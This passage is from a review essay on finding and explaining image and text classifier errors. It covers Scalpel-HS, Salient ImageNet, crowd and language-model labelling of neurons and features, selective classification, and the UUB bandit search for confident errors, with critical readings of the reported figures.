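| Test set and network | Spurious concepts: UUB | Spurious concepts: Scalpel-HS | Missing concepts: UUB | Missing concepts: Scalpel-HS |
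|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Places, DenseNet | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| MIT67, ResNet | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| MIT67, DenseNet | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report an average gain of 31% in F1 over UUB, the mean of about 44% for spurious concepts and about 18% for missing ones. For missing concepts on Places, the gain was under 5% with either network. This is a little disappointing, because the should-know task was meant to reveal missing concepts.

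The researchers also write that Scalpel-HS had the best result on every metric, but their table has two exceptions, both for missing concepts with ResNet. On Places, UUB had higher recall, 0.63 against 0.53. Dividing recall by precision shows that UUB achieved this by flagging more than 1.5 times as many images, a larger share of which were false alarms. On MIT67, a simple method that picks the images least like the training data had slightly higher precision, 0.663 against 0.653. This second exception may be a copying error, since the table lists the same three figures under DenseNet and spurious concepts.

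A more important caveat is that the networks performed badly. Between 21% and 39% of images picked at random were confident errors. When errors are that common, the neighbours of one error are likely to be errors too. If a model were wrong on only 2% of images, most of the neighbours would probably be correct predictions, and Scalpel-HS's precision could be much lower. The study did not test such a model.

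### What the people added

The researchers also ran Scalpel-HS without workers and with only the really-knows task. With 300 annotated images, the full method was 26% better in precision and 10% better in recall than the fully automatic version. The should-know task accounted for 5% of each. Most of the human contribution to precision therefore came from naming what the saliency maps highlighted. The should-know task helped precision most when there were few annotations.

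These numbers measure how well the method finds errors. A description could also show a developer what to fix, even if it flags no further images, but the ablation can't measure that benefit.

The annotation did go a long way. On Places, the 300 annotated images were equal in number to about 20% of the planted errors, and the method found over 60% of those errors, or roughly three per annotated image. On MIT67 it found 42%, or about two per annotated image. (The paper gives the size of the Places test set as 1,000 images. But it also counts 1,115 errors from spurious concepts alone and calls 300 images 3% of the set, so the real number was probably about 10,000.)

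### Flaws it described well and badly

Finding an error is easier than finding the right reason for it. For ResNet, the researchers also measured how well Scalpel-HS recovered each planted flaw:

| Planted flaw | Errors on Places | F1 | Errors on MIT67 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious person (kindergarten) | 488 | 0.71 | 158 | 0.56 |
| Spurious bed (bedroom) | 618 | 0.75 | 545 | 0.47 |
| Spurious chair (conference room) | 9 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.00 |
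| Missing oven (kitchen) | 45 | 0.44 | 330 | 0.54 |
| Missing sink (bathroom) | 60 | 0.36 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Missing wine glass (dining room) | 162 | 0.67 | 166 | 0.44 |
| Missing sofa (living room) | 98 | 1.00 | 76 | 0.62 |
| Missing woman at table (conference room) | 16 | 0.13 | 207 | 0.08 |
| Missing boy wearing shirt (kindergarten) | 47 | 0.12 | 66 | 0.59 |

The chair produced so few errors that ResNet may hardly have learned to rely on it. The researchers took overfitting during training as evidence that the networks had learned the flaws, but overfitting does not show whether a network relied on any particular concept.

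The researchers say that Scalpel-HS exposed every planted flaw except the chair on MIT67. That overstates its success with the woman at the table, where it found about 11 of 207 errors on MIT67, and about five in six of the images it flagged were wrong. One likely reason is that a saliency map marks pixels, so if it highlights a woman and a table, a worker can't tell whether the model used the woman, the table or the fact that she was sitting at it. Another is that few people would say that a conference room needs a woman at the table, or that a kindergarten needs a boy in a shirt. The researchers picked these concepts because they were frequent in the images, so the should-know task was unlikely to produce them. The better score for the boy's shirt on MIT67 suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

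The network's training images showed sofas in other rooms but never in living rooms, and it classified a living room with a sofa as a dorm room. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues describe this error as (Living Room, −sofa, Dorm Room), but they note on the study's companion page that the sofa also counts as a false positive for the dorm room. The network may therefore have used the sofa as evidence of a dorm room, and a developer would be wrong to read "−sofa" as "the model overlooked the sofa." The same page marks an incorrect description beside each of its showcased examples, so the triples need checking.

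Scalpel-HS also described "natural" errors, which the researchers had not planted. In one, the model mistook a hospital room for a bathroom because of a sink and a counter. In another, it mistook a kitchen for a bathroom and missed the oven and the counter. They report that such descriptions helped them detect 19% more natural errors from spurious concepts and 38% more from missing ones. The true labels confirm that these predictions were wrong, but the study does not confirm why the model made them. The explanation for the hospital room is plausible, and someone could test it by painting over the sink in the image.

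### One extractor in several roles

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues used Neural Motifs at nearly every stage. They used it to identify the concepts they removed from the training images, to generate the workers' initial list of concepts, to extract the features that determined the partitions, and to determine whether a test error counted as planted or natural. Yet they reported that its performance was only 33% for classifying objects and 59% for relations.

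Suppose the extractor detects free-standing ovens but not ovens built into a wall. The kitchens "without ovens" in the training data would still contain built-in ovens, so the network would learn to use those and miss only the free-standing kind. The list of suggestions shown to workers would then include free-standing ovens, the objects the network misses. The method would look good partly because the extractor's failure to detect built-in ovens affected both the planted flaw and the list of suggestions. It would not have this advantage if the flaw involved objects the extractor can't detect.

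Workers could add missing concepts, which should reduce the problem. But adding one meant typing a name and drawing a box, while accepting a suggestion took a click, and the study doesn't report how often workers added anything. The partitions have no such correction. Adding the extractor's labels to the purely visual features improved precision and recall at almost every budget, and part of that improvement could come from the overlap with the planted flaws. A fairer test would base the planted flaws on objects people had labelled by hand.

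### When the model is right for other reasons

Scalpel-HS describes only errors, so it doesn't show whether the same descriptions also fit correct predictions. Suppose a network never uses ovens and recognises most kitchens correctly by their cupboards. The description "−oven" would fit all its errors, but it would also fit its successes, so the missing oven would not explain why the network failed on one kitchen and not on another. To make the description convincing, the researchers would need to show that the network misses ovens more often when it is wrong.

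Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024) made this comparison for text in *XCrowd*. Their models perform relation extraction, deciding from a sentence how two named things are related, such as whether Fred and Percy are siblings. Workers on the platform Toloka judged the relation themselves and then highlighted the words that mattered to their judgement. Three people annotated each sentence, and the majority decided. To find which words mattered to the models, the researchers used methods such as LIME, which hides different words in a sentence and estimates each word's importance from the changes in the prediction.

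On the larger of two datasets, LIME explanations matched the workers' words less closely when the models were wrong. Their precision fell from 0.95 on correct predictions to 0.46 on errors for an older type of network, and from 0.78 to 0.44 for SpanBERT, a pretrained language model. But the researchers also tried a crude rule that ignores the model and marks every word between the two names. Its precision fell too, from 0.69 to 0.47 on the first network's predictions and from 0.66 to 0.47 on SpanBERT's. So about half of the drop appears even when the explanation contains no information about the model. Sentences with many irrelevant words between the names are probably harder for the models and also lower the precision of any explanation.

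Smirnova and colleagues found two kinds of exceptions. In some cases, the prediction was correct although the highlighted words were quite different from the human ones. SpanBERT, for instance, could identify a cause of death from words that often appear near one, such as a date and a place. In other cases, a model used the right words but chose the wrong relation because two relations, such as a person's origin and country of residence, were hard to tell apart.

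They then tried to predict errors on new sentences by checking whether the words important to the model resembled any that workers had highlighted for the same relation. For SpanBERT, this caught 98% of the errors, though flagging every prediction would catch them all, and only 23% of its warnings were correct, compared with 31% for random guessing. A decision tree that combined the explanations with ordinary features of the sentence did better. It caught 43% of the errors, and 51% of its warnings were correct. Without the explanations, those figures fell to 38% and 48%, so the explanations helped a little.

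The same question arises when people judge images without seeing a model. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, asked what makes an image atypical of its class. From 117,000 photographs in 23 classes, such as "canoe", "muffin" and "firefighter", an algorithm chose the 10,000 that looked most unusual. Six of the authors annotated 1,000 each, and crowd workers annotated the other 4,000. They judged 1,925 atypical.

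The paper also lists 20 reasons an image can be atypical, covering its content, its quality, how visible the object is and how the picture was made. In a sample of 220 atypical images, 60% showed the object in an unusual context, and 36% used an unusual medium, such as a doll in place of a person. In 29%, the context looked more like that of another class. Unlike Scalpel-HS, these descriptions could help developers anticipate failures before they have a model to test.

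The annotation tool shows each image beside random, representative and visually similar ones, so that workers can see what is normal for the dataset. In a test, 50 workers used each version of the tool, and each worker annotated only six images. Workers who saw all three kinds of comparison were the most accurate on atypical images. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although the paper's discussion says that context made workers "significantly better".

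Atypical images were harder for models:

| Network | Correct on typical images | Correct on atypical images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 64% | 43% |
| InceptionV3 | 58% | 39% |
| VGG19 | 56% | 23% |

Three commercial image-recognition services also did worse on atypical images. Given five guesses per image, they were right on an average of 27% of typical images and 18% of atypical ones.

But people and models often disagreed about individual images. DenseNet121 had learned to recognise canoes by the water around them, so it labelled typical canoes correctly for a reason that people would reject, and it also labelled a surfer a canoe. It correctly labelled a small helicopter in a cloud of smoke "firefighter", apparently because of the smoke. The annotators had called that image atypical because it showed neither a fire engine nor a firefighter. The smoke may be a reasonable clue that they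 overlooked, and the authors suggest that judges should perhaps look at saliency maps before deciding what is atypical. Their judgements would then predict failures better, but would no longer be independent of the model.

### Deciding when a model should abstain

The *Perspective* study proposes using the reasons an image is atypical to decide when a model should hand it to a person, but doesn't test the idea. This would probably not be enough by itself, because even if every atypical image went to a person, DenseNet121 would still be wrong on 36% of the typical ones.

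In the master's thesis *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*, Chen (2022) had already used the should-know task to build SceneRejector, an abstention system. Such systems usually reject predictions below a confidence threshold, which lets confident errors through. SceneRejector uses the objects the model relied on to decide whether to reject a prediction.

Chen reused the Scalpel-HS workers' ratings and the ResNet networks with planted flaws. The system needs a list of relevant objects for each class. The ratings alone did not work well, because workers often gave high scores to relations such as "oven in room", which made "room" look relevant to everything. Chen added objects that were frequent in one class and rare in others, then checked the final lists by hand. The bathroom list sensibly included a toilet, a shower and a mirror, but the bedroom list included cats and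 a banner, so the lists don't seem to reflect only what people think a model should know.

A program then matched the highlighted regions of each saliency map to objects on the lists. For each class, Chen trained a decision tree that used these objects to accept or reject predictions. The training examples came from 225 correct and 225 wrong predictions.

The evaluation took account of the cost of mistakes. If a correct prediction is worth 1, a rejection is worth 0 and a wrong prediction costs k, the average value of a classifier is

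V = (1 − ρ) × (α − k(1 − α))

where ρ is the share of predictions it rejects and α is its accuracy on the rest. With k = 4, a classifier that accepts everything and is 90% accurate has a value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If it rejects 20% of cases and is 97% accurate on the others, its value rises to 0.8 × (0.97 − 0.12) = 0.68. For a perfectly calibrated model, accepting a prediction is worthwhile only if its confidence is above k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 in this case.

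Many of the wrong predictions that SceneRejector caught had a confidence above 0.8. In the eight cases that Chen presents in detail, only 14% to 46% of the predictions it rejected were correct. But a simple confidence threshold alone, tuned on 300 other images, gave the best value in five of those cases. In the other three, the best system combined the threshold with SceneRejector.

The comparison put SceneRejector at a disadvantage, as Chen acknowledges. To simplify the task, Chen turned the classifier into a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "bedroom or not?". If the network mistakes a kitchen for a kindergarten, its answer to the bedroom question is still correct, so many of the planted errors disappeared. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from nearly 0.4 to below 0.1 for most classes. Confidence thresholds work well in those conditions, so the object lists could add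 little. Chen found some signs that SceneRejector helps more when calibration is poor, but had only 13 data points.

The training also undermined the purpose of using human standards. Chen labelled every correct prediction "accept", even when the model was right for reasons people would reject. The decision trees therefore learned which objects go with correct answers, and were not trained to reject a kitchen that the model recognised by a chair. Chen suggests asking crowd workers to check these labels. The resulting system would accept only predictions made for reasons people find acceptable, but it would sometimes reject correct answers, and its users would have to decide whether to accept that.

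*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) bases abstention on concepts that an algorithm learned, so nobody has to specify what a scene such as a kitchen should contain. The algorithm learned 55 concepts for images on which the classifier is certain and 35 for images on which it is uncertain. The system first rejects images with the concepts most associated with uncertainty. These concepts helped it reject images unlike the training data.

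## Naming a network's internal features: crowd workers and language models

SECA and Scalpel-HS both start from a prediction and use a saliency map to show people what influenced it. Researchers can also start with the units inside the network. An image network consists of layers of these units, also called neurons, and each unit produces a number, its activation, in response to an image. If the photographs in a large collection that most strongly activate one unit all contain lamps, the unit may be a lamp detector, and a crowd worker can name it without knowing anything about networks. Researchers can measure activations exactly, which avoids some of the problems SECA has with saliency maps. But a unit can respond strongly to lamps and still have little influence on the network's answer.

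### Sixty images per unit

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks of the same design. One had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and the other 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. To find which part of an image a unit responded to, the researchers covered one small square of the image at a time, in about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed.

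A Mechanical Turk worker then saw the relevant parts of the 60 images that activated one unit most, and did three things:

1. Name what the images had in common, in the worker's own words.
2. Mark the images that did not fit the name.
3. Assign the name to one of six categories: simple elements and colours, materials, surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

Three of the images were decoys that did not activate the unit, and workers could not submit the task until they had marked all three as misfits. The unit's precision was the share of the 60 images that fitted the name, and the researchers set a cut-off of 75% for further analysis. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple shapes, while those in later layers responded more often to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the object network, although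 it was trained without object labels.

The precision score improves on simply accepting a name, but the same worker chose the name and judged the fit. A vague name such as "indoor things" would score well. Units that score below 75% may also matter to the network, just as some splits that Parikh and Grauman's workers couldn't name were useful for telling animals apart.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested which objects the scene network needed to recognize a scene. They deleted objects from a photograph one by one, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. This is good evidence that the network uses beds to recognize bedrooms, but it does not show which units are responsible.

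### Core and spurious features in ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked workers the narrower question of whether a feature is part of the object. They called a feature core if it is always part of the object and spurious if it only tends to appear alongside it, as fingers do with a plaster.

Their features were the 2,048 units just before the output of a network trained to resist adversarial noise, because the units of such networks are easier for people to recognise. At this point in a network, a unit's contribution to a class score is its activation times a weight. The importance of feature j for class i is therefore

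importance(i, j) = (average activation of j on images predicted as i) × (weight from j to i)

A feature with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the score. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each class. The choice doesn't depend on errors, so it can reveal a spurious feature even when the network labels every image of the class correctly.

For each pair of class and feature, five workers saw the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps of the relevant pixels, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. They also saw a definition of the class and three typical photographs. They voted on whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. The researchers counted a feature as spurious if at least three workers chose a separate object or the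 background. Votes are much easier to combine than names, so the researchers avoided most of SECA's problems with synonyms.

The first round covered 232 classes, chosen mainly from those that networks classified best and worst. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the coverage to all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| | First round | All of ImageNet |
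|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and feature | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with five spurious features out of five | 3 | 15 |

According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers judged the 3,840 new pairs at $0.10 per answer, which comes to only about $1,900 before any platform fees.

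Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. Workers judged one feature, apparently mountains, to be spurious for skis, marmots and the Alpine ibex, but core for valleys and volcanoes. A spurious feature may also be reasonable evidence. A flame isn't part of a matchstick, but when it is bright enough to hide the matchstick, it is the best clue in the photograph. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that some spurious signals, such as a person's gender or race, may not show up in a heatmap.

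### What adding noise to the features showed

The workers' votes don't show whether a network depends on a spurious feature. To test this, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the region that activated the feature and measured the loss of accuracy. With image x, noise z and a mask m that runs from 0 outside the region to 1 inside it, the altered image is

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength. They used σ = 0.25, which leaves the image easy for a person to recognise.

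An ordinary network, ResNet-50, correctly classified 95.4% of the test photographs of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on the most damaging spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on the least damaging core region. That criterion is rather lenient because it compares extremes. But across four ordinary networks, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much on average as noise on core regions.

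The noise test provides evidence about the network that votes can't, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. It also covers networks other than the one that supplied the features. But the photographs for each feature were the 65 that activated it most, so the drakes tested had an especially strong water signal, and the loss on a typical drake could be smaller. The mask is also approximate, so noise meant for the water may fall on part of the bird.

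The test assumes that a feature means the same thing in all 65 photographs, but workers had judged it from only five. Singla and Feizi therefore asked other workers to compare the heatmaps for the highest and lowest activations among the 65. In 152 of 160 cases, the majority said both sets showed the same thing. In the extension to all of ImageNet, with 260 photographs per feature, the rate was 96% for core features and 87% for spurious ones. The dataset is therefore less reliable for spurious features, which are the ones an auditor would most want to use.

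### A labelling game and a single expert

A feature near the output can combine things that earlier layers represent separately. In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) had people label nine layers of a network. For 50 correctly classified photographs from ten classes, they grouped the units in each layer that responded to the same region, which gave 1,954 regions to label.

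The 210 participants, mostly computer engineering students, labelled them in an online game. A player saw only the highlighted region of a photograph and had to guess the class. The player could uncover more of the image by giving up points, and then typed in the features that had helped. The researchers hid the rest of the image because people who recognise the whole picture tend to label that instead. For example, someone who sees a football pitch will write "soccer field" for a patch of grass.

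The game introduced its own bias, because players named what helped them guess. For a photograph of a church, they labelled one region "steeple" and "cross" although it mostly covered sky. The language software also failed to merge "cross" with "crucifix". As a check, the researchers tested the top five labels for tench with TCAV, and all five had a statistically significant influence. One was "person", so this network too had apparently learned to use the angler as a cue.

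In *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) relied on one expert instead of a crowd. Their system, ConceptExtract, cuts images into patches and arranges similar ones side by side. The expert marks a few patches that show a concept, such as "shadow", and a few that don't. A small network learns from these examples and gives every other patch a score between 0 and 1. The expert corrects the network's most informative mistakes, and the cycle repeats until the scores look right.

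With a single expert, there are no synonyms to merge, and the expert can immediately check whether the model does worse on patches with shadows. In a test on road scenes, this kind of analysis suggested what training data to add, and adding it improved the model. But the system finds only concepts that this one person notices in the patches, so a crowd is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

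### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

A name based on a neuron's top images may be wrong for the other images that activate it. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured how often neurons respond to images that don't fit their label. The labels came from software, and the test images came from Google searches. One neuron, labelled "central reservation" (the strip that divides a road), responded to 96% of images with a central reservation and 85% of images without one. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced the second figure to 20%, and a threshold of 60% reduced it to 3%.

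Combining neurons also helped. One "skyscraper" neuron responded to 55% of images without skyscrapers, but four such neurons responded together to only 13%. However, the four together also detected fewer skyscrapers, 81% compared with 99% for the one.

The researchers then checked these error margins on 1,050 photographs from another collection, after Mechanical Turk workers had filled in missing annotations. The false-alarm rate was significantly below the margin for 13 of 33 labels at the lowest threshold and 23 of 33 at the highest. Some margins clearly failed, such as the one for "buffet" at a threshold of 20%, where the false-alarm rate was 26% instead of the expected 12%.

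The 12% is the share of images without buffets that trigger the neuron. Dalal and colleagues mistakenly interpret it to mean that when the neuron responds, "buffet" is wrong at most about 12% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet, the neuron will respond to at most those 10 and to about 120 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of its responses will be false alarms.

Crowd tests of neuron labels usually miss this problem. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is to show raters only highly activating inputs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the named concept across a whole dataset. Paying three workers to check every image would have cost about $600 per label.

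They reduced this to $0.72. SigLIP, an image-text model, first predicted which images contained the concept. The researchers sampled mostly images with both a strong activation and a likely match, then gave those images less weight to keep the estimate unbiased.

Worker errors were the other obstacle. Even for clear concepts such as lizards, 13% of answers were wrong. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, one worker will correctly tick about 9 of them and wrongly tick about 129 others. A second opinion helps less than one might expect. By Bayes' rule, if two workers both say "lizard" and make independent errors, the probability that they are right is

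(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the votes with SigLIP's guess for each image, which reduced the number of ratings they needed about fivefold.

They used this procedure to compare five automatic labelling methods on 200 neurons. The best method, Linear Explanations, chose labels from a fixed list and had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that used language models to write descriptions, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, both scored 0.12, possibly because they considered only the strongest activations, which made their descriptions too specific. The comparison somewhat favoured Linear Explanations, because both it and the procedure use SigLIP, but it still came first when the researchers left SigLIP's guesses out of the vote counting. Even the best labels described the neurons poorly. The language models were older ones,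 GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, so the result is weak evidence about how the models of late 2026 would perform.

### Automatic extraction since ACE

Software has meanwhile improved at finding concepts for someone to name. ACE puts each image patch in exactly one group. A later method, ICE, and Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), use non-negative matrix factorisation instead. Each patch has a row of activations in a table A, and the method looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

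A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one patch. A patch can be mostly dirt and partly trouser leg. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the images that contain it and repeats the analysis in an earlier layer, where the parts may still be separate. CRAFT measures each concept's importance by varying the amounts of all the concepts and calculating how much of the change in the output is due to that concept.

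ICE cuts up images regardless of what the network responds to, and CRAFT crops them at random. The 2026 method by Bianchi and colleagues uses the network's own activations to decide where to crop. It also discards groups whose patches are too dissimilar and merges near-duplicates, leaving 4 to 12 concepts per class.

None of these methods produces words for the concepts it finds. Fel and colleagues list what their concepts for "chain saw" "seem to be": the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. As with ACE, somebody still has to look at the patches and guess what each concept is.

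### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of this guessing, especially for features of other language models. Researchers find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 read 40 passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote an explanation. It then tried to use the explanation to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. The process cost about $50 for 540 features.

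| Task | Annotator | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an image feature is core or spurious | Five crowd workers | $0.50 |
| Check a neuron's label on 90 images | Two crowd workers per image | $0.72 |
| Name an image neuron with MAIA | GPT-4o | $0.65 to $1.16 |
| Name a text feature from 40 passages | GPT-4.1 | $0.01 |
| Score that name | GPT-4.1 | $0.08 |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but names for text features clearly cost very little. Checking the names cost nine times as much as writing them.

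The checks may also be easier to pass than they look. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a test in which a language model sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. The software that built the test put more marks on the wrong passages (3.6 on average) than on the right ones (1.9). For 500 features of the language model GPT-2, a rule that only counted marks got 97% right, averaged over right and wrong passages, while language models that read the explanation got 84%. The rule was built using inside information about the number of marks on the wrong passages, but a version without it still scored 90% on 500 other features, against 84% for the language models.

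However, Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that any published ranking was wrong. In another test, without such clues, a model's predictions of a feature's activity correlated at 0.33 with the real activity when it used the right explanation, and at 0.01 when it used another feature's. So the explanations are informative, though a high score on the original test is poor evidence of that.

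A few studies compare models directly with people. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of features in image generators, gave a vision-language model the same instructions and fixed set of labels as human annotators. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new passages that should have activated a feature. People looked at 62 that failed to activate it and judged 79% indistinguishable from passages that did, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages. The language model had therefore mostly reproduced the pattern, and the feature was failing to activate on text that fit its description.

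Many studies use language models instead of people. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two language models name 75 features and rate their coherence. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.74, but both models could make the same mistakes. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a feature from its direction inside the network, without example passages. Crowd workers couldn't do this task because the input is a list of numbers.

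### What is left of the 2021 case for people

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues argued for human annotators by pointing to software that labelled an ambulance a bus. That argument is now mostly out of date, because current models can name the contents of a photograph, and they do it faster than people, who needed 28 minutes for ten. In 2024, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues suggested that language models could replace the players of their game, with some loss of transparency. But none of these studies had people and models name the same features from scratch, so they don't show whose names are better.

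There is still some reason to doubt how well models perceive images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of all questions correctly, so this doesn't mean that models usually misread images. The researchers had also built the exam from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The errors were mainly about position and direction (31%) and counting (23%), not about what an object is called.

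When naming concepts, models are probably weakest on details. A label like "oven" should be reliable, but "woman sitting at a table" or a label for a half-hidden object needs more care. Reading text in images was also among the models' least accurate tasks, although it was one of the easiest for people. That would matter for a planted bias like SECA's time stamps.

Two arguments for using people are stronger. First, people can judge what a model should rely on. A language model can easily predict that people expect an oven in a kitchen, but if the standard is what people find acceptable, somebody has to ask them, at least in doubtful cases like the matchstick's flame. Second, when one language model names a feature and another scores the name, a person's answer is a check independent of both models.

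That check works only if the person does the task. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West repeated a summarising task on Mechanical Turk for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They estimated from workers' keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. Summarising is well suited to chatbots, so the share could be much lower for images. SECA, Scalpel-HS and Salient ImageNet also predate ChatGPT. Oikarinen and colleagues ran their study later, but their workers only ticked pictures, fifteen for six cents, and so had little reason to consult a model. Workers are more likely to use one for tasks that ask for typed names or reasons.

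## Choosing which cases people check: algorithms tested with simulated answers

Every label costs money, whether it comes from a crowd worker or a language model, and a model in use makes far more predictions than anyone can check. Suppose the ambulance classifier has confidently labelled 5,000 photographs "van" and its owner can afford to check 100 of them. Several research groups have developed algorithms to pick the 100, choosing each photograph based on the answers so far. In nearly all of their experiments, they took the answers from the dataset's existing labels instead of asking people. These experiments therefore test how well the algorithms search, but not how well crowds answer.

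### The search problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem and proposed the first algorithm for it. They treat the model as a black box that returns a label and a confidence score, and assume no access to its training data. The user chooses a confidence threshold τ and a critical class c, for which false alarms are harmful. The search covers only inputs that the model assigned to c with confidence above τ. For example, if c is "van", the search looks for ambulances that the model confidently labelled as vans and ignores vans that it labelled as ambulances.

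The user has a budget of B queries to an oracle, which returns the true label of one input at a time. The utility of the query at step t is

u(x_t) = 1[o(x_t) ≠ c] − γ × cost(x_t)

where o(x_t) is the oracle's label. The first term is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cost of the label lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much the cost matters. With γ = 0.2, finding an error is worth 0.8 if the label costs the maximum, and checking a correct prediction at the same cost is worth −0.2. The aim is to choose the B inputs with the highest total utility.

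### Partitions and a bandit

The algorithm first divides the inputs into partitions with similar features and confidence scores. Each partition has a short description that lists conditions on the features, such as the presence of certain words in a review. Finding the best set of descriptions exactly is too hard, so the algorithm builds the set greedily, each time adding the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to a penalty for being long or for grouping dissimilar inputs.

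The second step is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' version, called UUB (Bandit for Unknown Unknowns), each partition is a machine. UUB checks one random input from every partition, and from then on it picks the partition i with the highest score:

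score(i) = average utility in i + √(2 log N / Nᵢ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of checks in partition i and N is the total number of checks. The second term is a bonus that favors partitions with few checks. After 100 checks, the bonus is about 1.5 for a partition with 4 checks and 0.6 for one with 25.

A slot machine never runs out, but a partition does. UUB therefore discounts old results, both in the average and in the counts. At time t, a result from an earlier time j has the weight

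(inputs left in the partition at t) / (inputs left in the partition at j)

If a partition had 8 inputs left when a result came in and has 4 left now, that result counts half. Results from a partition that UUB has not drawn from since keep their full weight. The theoretical case for this discount is weaker than it looks, because UUB draws at random within a partition, so an early draw is as informative about the remaining inputs as a recent one. In tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues, UUB still had the lowest regret (the shortfall from a policy that always picks the best partition) on three of four datasets. On the fourth, a standard discounted bandit did slightly better, but only when its discount was suitably tuned, and UUB needs no such tuning.

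### Two assumptions about where errors are

UUB works only if errors cluster. If 100 errors are spread evenly over ten equal partitions, each partition contains ten, and UUB can do no better than picking partitions at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that errors cluster when they come from a systematic gap in the training data, such as a lack of white dogs.

UUB also needs features that can describe the clusters. Suppose the classifier mislabels ambulances photographed in the rain, but the search's features record only the colours and shapes of the vehicles. The rainy photographs will be scattered over many partitions, so finding one will not help to find the next, even though the errors are systematic. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no learning algorithm could do better than blind search in that case.

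A more recent experiment shows how much this second assumption matters. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise groups of online comments, using the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 as features. They repeatedly added labels for the comments the classifier was least certain about, taking the labels from the dataset instead of asking an annotator. A few hundred labels were enough for groups such as "female" and "christian", whose comments tend to share words. For groups based on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", the same method barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. A neural network reached 86% accuracy on "disagree" with 250 labels, but it needed careful tuning. The dataset already defined these groups, so the experiment did not test whether the method would find a group that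 nobody had thought of.

### What the experiments showed

Lakkaraju and colleagues used four datasets, and in three of them they created the gap in the training data themselves:

| Data | Critical class | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Positive | Some groups of negative sentences removed from training |
| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences about films | Objective | Some groups of sentences removed from training |
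| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Training on electronics, testing on books |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Cat | Training only on black dogs and on cats that were not black |

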